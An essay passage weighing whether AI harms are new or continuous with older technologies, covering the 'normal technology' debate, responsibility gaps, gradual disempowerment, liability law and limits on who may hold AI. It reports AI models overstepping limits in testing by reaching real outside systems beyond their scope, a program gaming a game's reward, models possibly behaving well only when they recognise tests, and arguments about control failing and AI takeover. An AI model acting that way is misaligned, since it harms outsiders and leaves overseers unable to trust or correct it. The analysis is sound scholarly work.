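Somebody bought the cameras, the hiring games and the power looms to do a particular job, and they did it, even when the results were bad. The strongest argument for discontinuity concerns AI systems that do things nobody asked them to do. It has three steps:

1. Earlier technologies caused harm because people chose to cause it or risk it, or because a machine broke.
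2. Some AI systems choose means that nobody chose for them, and may come to pursue ends that nobody chose either.
3. AI can therefore cause harm by a route that earlier technologies did not have.

If the argument is sound, these harms have a new causal route, which is the second of the five senses of "new". The injuries themselves could be ordinary, such as stolen data or a death.

### Choosing the means

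There is good evidence that AI systems choose their own means. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor mention a program that, in a boat-racing game, learned to circle in one place and hit the same targets because that earned more points than finishing the race.

More recent cases have affected outsiders. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 attempts, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic applies to generally released models were off.

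Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a set-up mistake had left them online. These four cases look more like an old kind of accident, in which a soldier on an exercise is handed live ammunition and told it is blank. The test by the institute is better evidence for the second step, because the institute's staff meant the model to be online but did not choose what it did there.

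People set the goal in all these cases, so the cases are much weaker evidence about what goals a machine might have than about how it might pursue them. Developers train a model on examples and rewards, then test whether it behaves as they hoped. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. It lists as one limitation of this argument that the models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, good test results would be weak evidence about its aims.

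### Oxen, companies, markets and germs

The first step of the argument is false as stated, because people have always used things that act without orders. The question is how closely any of those things resembles an AI agent.

Animals have their own ends and choose how to pursue them. Under a rule in the Book of Exodus, if an ox gored someone to death, its owner went unpunished unless he knew it had a habit of goring. English common law later drew a similar line for tame animals. The comparison with AI partly fits, and it shows that law can deal with an agent that nobody can put on trial. But a farmer knows roughly what an ox can do, because oxen have hardly changed in thousands of years, whereas a new AI model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked six months earlier. An AI model may also be able to read about the safeguards its developers plan to use, which an ox can't do.

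*The Handover* (2023), by the political theorist David Runciman, describes states and corporations as artificial agents that people built long before AI. A company can pursue an aim that few of its staff care about, and it can outlive all of them. But the comparison with AI fails because a company acts through people, who can refuse, talk to a journalist or go to prison. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. In 2017 American courts sent an engineer and a manager to prison for their part in it. If an AI model behaved well only in tests, the deception would be much the same, but there might be no engineer who had planned it.

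Markets produce results that nobody chose. On 6 May 2010, for example, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, and automated trading probably contributed. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. A halt works because a market has no plan to get round it, but an AI agent with a goal might try to get round a halt as it would any other obstacle.

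Pathogens are the best precedent for something people cannot take back once it is loose. They copy themselves, spread without anyone's help and evolve resistance to drugs. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, died of smallpox after the virus apparently escaped from a laboratory in her building. A virus, however, adapts by blind trial and error over many generations and cannot anticipate a vaccine.

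Each troubling feature of AI agents has a precedent, but no earlier manufactured thing combined these features with the ability to plan and use language. Whether a new combination makes a new causal route depends on how strictly we read the test. A human could have taken every step that the models took. In 2019, police in Iowa arrested two security testers who had broken into a county courthouse under a contract with the state's courts, because the county said the state had no authority to permit the break-in. The testers could explain themselves, and prosecutors could charge them and later drop the charges. When a model exceeds its authority, its steps may be just as familiar, but no person decided to take them. That makes the route new, though less so than the original argument suggests.

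### Who answers for it

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. We hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could have understood and controlled it. The maker of an ordinary machine can describe its behaviour in a manual, and an operator who ignores the manual is to blame for what follows. But a machine that changes its own rules as it learns may do something that neither the maker nor the operator could have predicted. If it injures someone, it seems unfair to blame either. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007.

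Critics reply that releasing something unpredictable is a choice people can answer for, just as the owner of an ox known to gore can answer for keeping it. Deborah Johnson, who had argued that computers raise new species of old problems, wrote in 2015 that a responsibility gap is not inevitable and depends on which duties people assign to designers and users while developing the technology. Daniel Tigard went further in 2021 and denied that one exists.

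The critics are right about compensation, since a rule can make the owner pay without proof that the owner did anything wrong. They are less convincing about blame, because paying victims does not close the "retribution gap" that John Danaher described in 2016, in which victims want somebody to be punished but nobody deserves it.

An outside partner built the four misconfigured tests, Anthropic ran them, and a model took the actions, so each is only partly at fault. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the same problem among government officials and called it the problem of many hands.

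### The case for "normal technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, so they do not mean it is trivial. Their argument that AI's harms will be mostly familiar has four parts.

Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, innovation turns those methods into products, and diffusion spreads the products through society. Most benefits and harms come when people use a product, so rapid invention need not mean rapid upheaval. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to make each version safe enough to test on real roads before they could learn from it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

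"AI as Normal Technology" argues that organisations can keep control of AI. It accepts that AI's capabilities will probably grow indefinitely, but it distinguishes capability from power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and argues that people can stop a capable system from gaining power. The methods include audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and limiting each system's access to what it needs. Companies have a commercial reason to use them, because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Uber and Cruise were less careful with self-driving cars than Waymo, and both dropped out. Where the market fails, regulation can help, as it did with meatpacking and steamboats. The analysis excludes military AI, which is a large exception.

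Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero and that research could tell us. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think research could do the same for the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that takes an order to make paperclips so literally that it uses up the resources people need to survive. They argue that a robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would be taken out of use long before anyone let it run a factory. A system might deceive its testers, but they regard that as an engineering problem that AI can help solve.

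If people keep control of AI, the most important harms are those that people and organisations cause by pursuing their own interests, with AI as "an amplifier of existing instabilities in our society". Examples are inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press. This is the clearest form of the continuity thesis, but it depends on the argument that people will keep control.

### Six replies

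AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* answers each of the essay's theses. The project, a forecasting group, expects AI to begin improving itself (recursive self-improvement) within two to ten years and then to advance very fast.

The group argues that the most aggressive users determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals were slow to buy AI, but in one survey 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. The users who matter most in the group's forecast are AI companies, governments and armed forces. This is a good reply to the claim that institutions will slow the spread of AI. It is weaker as an argument that people will lose control to AI, because a doctor who asks ChatGPT for a second opinion still makes the decision.

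Narayanan and Kapoor also see limits on how fast AI can learn, as with self-driving cars. The group replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the limit comes from how much data current AI needs, which could change. Teenagers, however, already have sixteen years' experience of moving about. The forecast also doesn't require a sudden jump, since the group argues that continuous progress can still be dangerously fast.

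The third dispute is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Narayanan and Kapoor object that intelligence is not a single scale. The group answers that size is not a single scale either, yet a jumbo jet is still bigger than a human. It sees no reason why the best human performance so far should be the limit of what is possible.

The fourth reply is about control. A sensible password keeps out ordinary criminals, but a spy agency must also worry about the loyalty of its own staff, which no security rule can guarantee. The group thinks control will be valuable while AI is roughly as capable as people, but will fail against AI that is much more capable. Whether this is right depends on the previous dispute.

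The fifth reply, about speculative risk, is the most successful. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AI catastrophe with nuclear war, but forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The harms that Narayanan and Kapoor take most seriously, such as the erosion of social trust, also rest on guesses about the future. Uncertainty about a danger doesn't justify acting as if it were absent. In early March 2020, some people doubted that COVID-19 would become a disaster because disasters are rare, while others looked at how fast cases were growing.

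Last, the group objects to putting off preparation for dangers that may be decades away. It points out that we would be glad if earlier generations had used antibiotics more sparingly. That is true, but those generations would have needed to know which precautions to take, and that is harder to know for AI systems that nobody has built yet.

### The word "normal"

Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, argues in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026) that calling AI normal presents it as one more stage of progress that people can only accept. In her view, this hides the companies and governments that decide what gets built. She draws on the historian David Noble, who studied the automation of American machine tools after the Second World War. Noble argued that managers and the Air Force favoured machines programmed in an office over machines that recorded a skilled worker's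 movements, partly because programming in an office took control away from workers on the shop floor.

The objection is partly unfair, since Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that technology determines its own future, and they worry about who profits from it. But the comparison with electricity does assume that AI will spread widely, because nearly everyone ended up with electricity. Anyone who starts from that comparison will tend to ask how fast AI will spread, not whether some uses should spread at all. Watters also says that AI still does not work as advertised. That argument was stronger a few years ago, before agents could finish a day's skilled programming.

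### What 2026 has added

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote lecture in Seoul in July, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework is correct "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurs. He takes that possibility seriously but does not think it would change everything at once. An AI that builds its successor would not necessarily think like a human, transform the economy or become superintelligent. New medicines, for example, would still need clinical trials that can take 10 to 15 years. He also noted that "self-improvement" might mean only that a program tries thousands of small adjustments and keeps the ones that work.

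This position is reasonable, but it makes the framework harder to refute. If AI's effects stay familiar, the framework is right, and if they don't, a discontinuity has occurred. The framework needs a sign by which we could tell in advance which of these is happening.

Adoption has been fast and uneven. Hundreds of millions of people a week were using the leading systems little more than three years after ChatGPT came out. By comparison, only about half of American homes had electricity in 1925, more than forty years after the first power stations, though wiring a house is much harder than trying a free website. Most people's use of AI may still be light, but use inside AI companies is heavy. OpenAI reported in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. So the group's forecast about AI companies looks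 right, and Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right about most other workplaces.

OpenAI also estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Narayanan points out that an agent that succeeds half the time is useful if it always succeeds at the same tasks, because people can give it those tasks, but it needs constant checking if it fails at random. His team found that models' accuracy rose dramatically over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

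Reliability matters most when tasks depend on each other. If a project needs five tasks in a row and each succeeds independently 46% of the time, the whole project succeeds about 2% of the time (0.46^5). Raising the success rate of each task to 79% raises the project's to 31%, and raising it to 95% raises the project's to 77%. Steady progress on single tasks could therefore look like a sudden jump in what agents can do alone, which is another threshold effect.

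The amount of code shipped is a less reliable measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of a software engineer's work. If the other two-thirds had not changed, even instant coding would have raised output by half at most. So either a line of code is now worth less, or AI has sped up more of the job than he thinks. Anthropic says full self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable.

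Outsiders cannot easily check how close a discontinuity is. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative. A discontinuity could therefore begin without the public being able to tell.

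The evidence about control is the hardest to reconcile with the "normal technology" view. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, also thought the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low. But their main reason was the models' limited abilities, and they gave less weight to safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto it, though it removed nothing. If they are right, safety now depends mainly on limits in the models' abilities that everybody in this debate expects to change.

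The incidents in testing are more mixed evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a dangerous system to fail in a low-stakes setting before anyone trusts it with more, and these systems did misbehave in tests. The UK institute noticed the problem and has stopped giving models internet access as standard in such tests. But the tests reached real outsiders, so the stakes were higher than the testers had assumed. Detection was also slow. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January but was not found until August, after a search of 141,000 transcripts had missed it. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

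Narayanan and Kapoor also made two testable predictions in 2025. They wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting world events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction still holds, but narrowly. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question, compared with 20 points in spring 2025. The persuasion trial in which AI beat professional fundraisers does not refute the other prediction. Participants gave away part of a small bonus, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests of this kind because people often give to charity without any pressure.

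### Gradual routes to an unprecedented end

Both sides in this debate often imagine catastrophe as a sudden takeover by machines. Two other accounts begin with familiar harms and end with new ones.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two kinds. In a decisive catastrophe, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt collapse. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

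In her example, set in 2040, manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, unemployment and violations of rights have each done limited damage. People no longer agree on what is true or trust their governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, false stories spread in the confusion, governments cannot cooperate, and regional conflicts turn into larger wars.

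Such a process could end suddenly. Suppose a society has 100 units of resilience, loses eight a year to disruptions and restores five. It would survive a shock that removes 50 units in year 16, when it has 52 left, but not in year 17, when it has 49, even though its yearly losses and repairs had not changed.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She answers that the world is now far more connected, citing how COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is stronger evidence that disruption can spread than that recovery would be impossible, since most economies did recover. Her scenario also relies heavily on a fairly decisive attack at the end. Narayanan and Kapoor share her concern with accumulating harms but think these harms are unlikely to be existential. They note that her account still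 depends on attackers, whereas theirs requires only ordinary capitalism.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could cause harm without any attack. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to do the work. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been there. A government that depends on soldiers and officials has to worry about whether they will obey. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government, and the security forces did not open fire.

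If AI does most of the work, this protection weakens. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Firms that keep people in charge may lose to firms that do not, and the winners can use their money to influence politics. People also have less reason to learn skills they expect machines to take over. Kulveit and colleagues call the outcome relative disempowerment if people remain comfortable, perhaps living on investments or state payments, but decide less and less. They call it absolute disempowerment if AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

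Oil-rich states are a partial precedent, because some of their governments can fund themselves with oil money instead of taxing citizens, but they still need people as soldiers and clerks. Horses are another partial precedent. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about three million in 1960, after engines had taken over their work, although nobody meant them any harm. Unlike horses, people can own shares and vote, so they can use property and laws to protect themselves while they still have both.

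Large groups of people have lost all say over their lives before, under slavery and colonial rule, so the interest at stake is old. But in those cases other people gained the power, and they still needed the labour of those they ruled. If nobody's labour were needed, no earlier society would be a close precedent. Each step towards that situation could be an older harm made larger, even if the result were a new kind of harm.

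*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both accounts, points out that they assume AI will keep progressing. If progress stalled, there would still be work that only people can do, so people would keep some of their influence. The more immediate dispute is whether society could refuse to hand over control. Narayanan says that a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be dystopian whether or not the AI was aligned, so societies should prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues agree that aligning individual systems is not enough, but they expect those who hold back to lose to competitors who don't. Researchers could test this by tracking whether firms that keep human approval for important decisions survive as often as similar firms that remove it.

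### Electricity, weapons or a new species

Much of this disagreement is about which reference class to use, that is, which group of past cases a forecaster should use to predict a new one. AI belongs to several, and they lead to very different forecasts.

| Reference class | What it shares with AI | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Uses in almost every industry | Decades of adoption, familiar accidents, gradual regulation |
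| Nuclear power | Accidents that mainly hurt people nearby | Public backlash and slower growth |
| Nuclear weapons | Rival states that want it first | An arms race, secrecy and a chance of enormous harm |
| A new species | Pursuit of goals among other agents | Possible displacement of those already there |

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI accidents are better compared to nuclear power than to nuclear weapons. They argue that a country that adopts unsafe AI will mostly hurt itself, so it has no reason to race. That may be true of an AI system in a hospital, but it is less convincing for an agent on the internet, whose mistakes can cross a border at once.

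Even a single row of the table can contain several classes. The other human species died out after *Homo sapiens* spread across the world, but most species that people introduce to a new region do not take over. An old rule of thumb in ecology is that about one in ten establishes itself, and about one in ten of those becomes a pest. A forecaster who calls AI "a new species" still has to decide whether it is more like early humans or more like a typical introduced species.

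Averaging the classes does not help much, because the result depends almost entirely on the weight given to each class, which cannot be determined from the historical cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% if AI is like electricity and 20% if it is like a rival species. Someone who gives the rival species comparison a weight of 10% gets an overall risk of about 2%, and someone who gives it 50% gets about 10%.

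It is better to use a different reference class for each question. Electricity and computers are reasonable guides to how quickly factories will reorganise, and the arms race is a reasonable guide to how rival governments will behave. Animals, employees and companies are better guides than electricity to the behaviour of something that chooses its own means. Narayanan and Kapoor say there is no useful reference class for estimating AI risk, yet they use electricity to predict how AI will spread. They can defend this if they use electricity only to predict the speed of adoption. The comparison doesn't support their view that misalignment is improbable, because electricity has no aims that could be misaligned.

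### Signs of a discontinuity

Makrehchi's five tests were meant to show which kind of future we are in. The first, whether simple trends still predict how models perform, does not show which side is right. The AI Futures Project expects a smooth curve that becomes very steep, so the trend could hold until the change that the test is meant to detect.

Self-improvement without human oversight is a better sign, because both Narayanan and his critics accept that it would matter. But it comes in degrees, and the best evidence is confidential. A useful test would use a measure chosen in advance, such as the share of month-long research projects that agents finish without help, and outsiders would publish the results.

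The number of reported incidents is an unreliable measure of whether audits and incident reports reduce harm. A fall could mean that systems behave better, or that they are better at recognising tests. To interpret a fall, auditors would need to plant some misbehaviour themselves and measure how much of it the monitors catch.

Limits on computing power, energy and data are evidence of how fast change could come. At $2,400 a day per researcher, AI labour is still expensive enough to ration, but cheap AI could spread without doing anything unprecedented. The last test is whether jobs, schools and law adapt within years. It would detect gradual disempowerment only if "adapting" meant that people kept their influence, since a society could adapt smoothly to people having less and less influence.

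None of the five tests directly measures whether machines cause harm in a way that people would not. That would require a human baseline, and the figure of nine in 43 has none. Researchers could give skilled human security testers the same task, instructions and internet access, in a copy of the outside world where they could do no damage, and count how many went beyond the task's scope. If about a fifth did, the model would be repeating a common human failing, but if hardly any did, the difference would be a first measurement of what the machine's own choices add.

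## What the answer changes in law and policy

If an AI agent broke into a company's computers, the company would mainly want to know who should pay, even if an experiment had shown that AI agents go beyond their instructions far more often than people do. Who should pay depends on what existing law can do, which is a separate question from whether the harm is new.

Factory accidents were an old harm that needed new law. An injured worker in 1900 could sue his employer, but he had to prove the employer had been careless. He usually lost if a fellow worker had caused the accident, or if he had known the job was dangerous. In the 1910s most American states replaced these lawsuits with workers' compensation, under which employers pay fixed sums no matter who was at fault.

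Attachment to a chatbot is one of the better candidates for a new route to injury, but a Florida lawsuit over it relied on ordinary legal claims. Sewell Setzer, who was 14, killed himself in 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother sued the company, with claims that included wrongful death and defective design. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that the company had argued its chatbot was software and so not a product. The company also claimed that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Brittain (2025) reported the judge's answer that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. The parties agreed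 to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

### The law of the horse

American lawyers had much the same argument about the internet. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, Easterbrook (1996), a federal judge, told a conference on internet law that its subject made no more sense than "the law of the horse". People buy and race horses, and horses kick people, but a student who read only the cases about horses would understand neither the law of sales nor the law of injuries. Easterbrook thought it better to learn the general rules and apply them to horses. He also argued against writing special laws based on lawyers' beliefs about computers, because those beliefs were likely to be false.

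Easterbrook accepted that computers made copying cheaper. He wrote that this might call for more prosecutors, but that "movement along a cost continuum does not call for change in legal substance". This applies the continuity thesis to lawmaking, but his own essay contains a counterexample. He notes that the printing press also made copying cheaper, and that this created the demand for copyright law. He also favored some legal change himself, proposing new property rights in internet addresses, where there were none.

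Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, replied with the example of an old harm, children getting hold of pornography. A shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child and refuse the sale. A website in 1999 had no way to detect that a visitor was a child, so the same rule stopped working. Lawmakers could change the rule or push software makers to change the design, for example by building browsers that told websites only that the user was a minor.

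Lessig argued more broadly that law is one of four things that regulate behaviour, along with social norms, prices and the design of a place or program. A law may depend on the other three without anyone noticing until one of them changes. In this example, the law adjusted slowly. The Supreme Court struck down most of a federal ban on indecent material online in 1997, and it upheld a state's age checks for pornography sites only in 2025.

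Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, proposed that a technology is legally "exceptional" if law or legal institutions have to change systematically to preserve the existing balance of values, or to replace that balance where necessary. This test is stricter than Moor's idea of a policy vacuum, which requires only one missing rule. Railways pass the test because accidents on them helped make negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, a general standard for injuries. Radio passes because the United States created a new commission to regulate it. Neither had to cause a new kind of injury to pass, and trains caused the same kinds of injury as carts.

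Calo expected robots to pass the test as well, because courts usually hold people responsible only for the kinds of harm they could have foreseen, and robots would sometimes surprise everyone involved. He based this on what he called the essential qualities of robotics. Balkin, in *The Path of Robotics Law*, distrusted that method because what seems essential about a technology depends on how people use it, and uses change. For example, many people thought governments could never regulate the early internet, and Lessig had to point out that its design was a choice programmers could reverse.

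### Who pays for a rogue agent

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, makes an argument like Easterbrook's about tort law, under which people sue for injuries. Judges adapted it to cars, aircraft and the internet without replacing it, and Lior sees no evidence that AI will be different. (Lior's list of adaptations includes workers' compensation, which is a poor example, because legislatures introduced it after tort law had failed injured workers.)

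Lior thinks that misuse and malfunctions fit existing rules fairly easily, but that misalignment is harder because whether someone could have foreseen the harm depends on how broadly a court describes it. Nobody could have predicted exactly what Claude Mythos 5 did when it went beyond the scope of a British security test, but many people had warned that models might exceed their instructions. How broadly a court describes the harm can therefore determine who pays and whether the harm counts as new. Lior wants courts to describe misalignment broadly, since developers could otherwise escape every claim by arguing that their models are unpredictable.

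Other old doctrines could help. Employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, but usually not for wrongs they commit while pursuing their own business. Lior argues that an AI agent has no business of its own, so whoever is best placed to control it should always pay. If victims cannot tell which company's model harmed them, courts could divide the damages among the companies by market share. California's highest court allowed this in 1980 for women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. Many firms had sold the drug in identical form.

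A German ruling of June 2026 supports Lior's argument. The court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the statements themselves. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, places the case in a long-running debate over whether internet companies are more like telephone companies, which are not responsible for what callers say, or newspapers, which are responsible for what they print. The court treated the summaries as Google's own expression, so it did not need a new legal category.

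The best case against Lior is that the old doctrines give these results only if judges change them. An employer is liable for a wrong its employee commits, but software cannot commit a legal wrong, and the standard American summary of agency law treats a program as its user's tool. Without employer-style liability, a victim may have to prove negligence, which Lior concedes is a poor fit for now because nobody agrees on which precautions are reasonable. Hawthorne adds in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that reasonable care may not remove the danger to outsiders. If so, a careful developer would owe injured outsiders nothing.

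Strict liability, which requires payment without proof of carelessness, would fill the gap. But strict liability for defective products covers only products, and courts have usually seen software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The Florida ruling treated software as a product, but one trial judge's decision does not bind other courts.

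Liability law has another weakness when harms are very large. Suppose a company worth $10 billion releases a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $1 million. It has no financial reason to spend $2 million on a precaution that would remove the danger. Weil (2026) argues in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* for changes that would hold companies accountable for catastrophic risks. In a 2024 paper, Weil had proposed charging them extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse. This would be a change for American courts, which normally award such damages only for malice or recklessness. It would also require them to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, on which experts disagree widely.

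California passed two relevant statutes in 2025. One stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Lior could welcome it, since it protects an old rule. The other supports the case for new law. It requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, at least every three hours, to remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to software. People injured by a violation can sue. Juries no longer have to decide without guidance what a careful company would have done, which was Lior's worry about negligence.

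The White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but experts doubt that American law covers rogue agents, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). That doubt is a problem for the policy because lawsuits deter companies only if victims can win them. In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed a bill to make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bipartisan group of senators has called for criminal as well as civil liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Congress has enacted neither proposal.

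Lior is probably right about most harms to a company's own customers. The argument is weaker for harms an agent causes to strangers, and weakest for disasters too large for any company to pay for.

### Two kinds of mistake

Treating a new harm as an old one can delay a remedy for decades. In 1928 the US Supreme Court held that tapping a telephone line was not a search, because the police had not entered the suspect's property. Congress restricted wiretapping in 1934, but the Court kept its rule until 1967.

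Mistaking an old harm for a new one means discarding rules that work, and it may excuse whoever is responsible. When a chatbot on Air Canada's website promised a customer a discount, the airline told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay. If it had agreed, any business could have avoided keeping its promises by having software make them.

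Special treatment can also be hard to withdraw. In 1996 Congress shielded websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, although a newspaper that prints a libellous letter can be sued. Supporters credit the law with making open forums possible, while critics say it protected companies that profited from abuse they knew about. Businesses that depended on this protection grew large and had strong reason to defend it.

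*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, with many claims similar to those Meta had settled in August. Reusing a legal theory is much faster than waiting for a statute, but it could lead to the wrong remedy if chatbots harm people differently than social media does. Limits on endless scrolling, for example, would do little for someone whose chatbot agrees with his delusions.

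Lawmakers can limit the harm from either mistake by setting a date to reconsider the law. The Dutch Embryo Act prohibited creating embryos for research, but required a review of the ban after five years in case moral views had changed. A law on AI agents could expire unless legislators renewed it. An expiry date would suit a rule about liability better than a rule meant to prevent irreversible harm.

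### Who may hold powerful AI

A wrong answer does the most harm when a government is considering whether to restrict who may build or possess powerful AI. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures designed for superintelligence, such as licences for developers and bans on models that anyone can download, would make things "much worse" if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

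Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restrictions would worsen the ordinary harms they expect from AI, because a few licensed companies would face less competition and gain political influence. A flaw in one model would also reach more people, much as a shared hiring model rejects the same applicants at every employer that uses it. Enforcement would have to become harsher as knowledge of how to build AI spread and the cost of building it fell. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand failures, for instance by strengthening its defences and avoiding dependence on a few suppliers.

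People who fear losing control of AI answer that resilience helps only with failures that society can survive. Suppose each holder of a very powerful model has an independent 1% chance per year of causing an irreversible disaster. With five holders the yearly risk is about 5%, and with 100 it is about 63%. People with this fear would rather have few holders and deal with the resulting concentration of power through public oversight and competition law, because a monopoly can be broken up later.

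If each holder's chance is only one in a million a year, the risk from 100 holders is about 0.01% a year, and the harm from concentrated power could easily outweigh it. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. The two camps also overlap, because restricting AI to a few companies could speed up the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

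A 2023 *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Critics who share this view argue that attention is limited, and that speculation about future machines helps companies whose present products do damage. *Big bang, low bar* objects that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to ignore the danger altogether, but giving the danger the attention it deserves can still leave less for present harms.

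Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, recruited 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, another 4,800 Americans. Separate groups read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, or how much those outcomes would matter.

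In the third experiment, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read. Headlines about existential risk raised the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. These headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The main exception was in the second experiment, where ratings of how much those harms would matter fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the larger third experiment, the same ratings rose by 0.11, which could easily be chance.

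The experiments provide good evidence that people can worry about both, but little evidence about budgets or legislation. Someone filling in a survey can give every danger a high score, while a parliamentary committee has to divide limited time between subjects. Years of news coverage may also affect people differently from five headlines. The critics are mostly worried about ministers, editors and funders, whom the experiments did not study.

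Policy examples are mixed. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias and privacy from their 2026 report and left those topics to other bodies. One House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue on the same day that a leading Senate Democrat published a plan for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. A better test would track grants, inspectors and committee hours devoted to present harms, before and after events that raised alarm about extinction. Researchers would need to compare countries where that alarm was strong with similar ones where it was not.

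### Measures that serve both concerns

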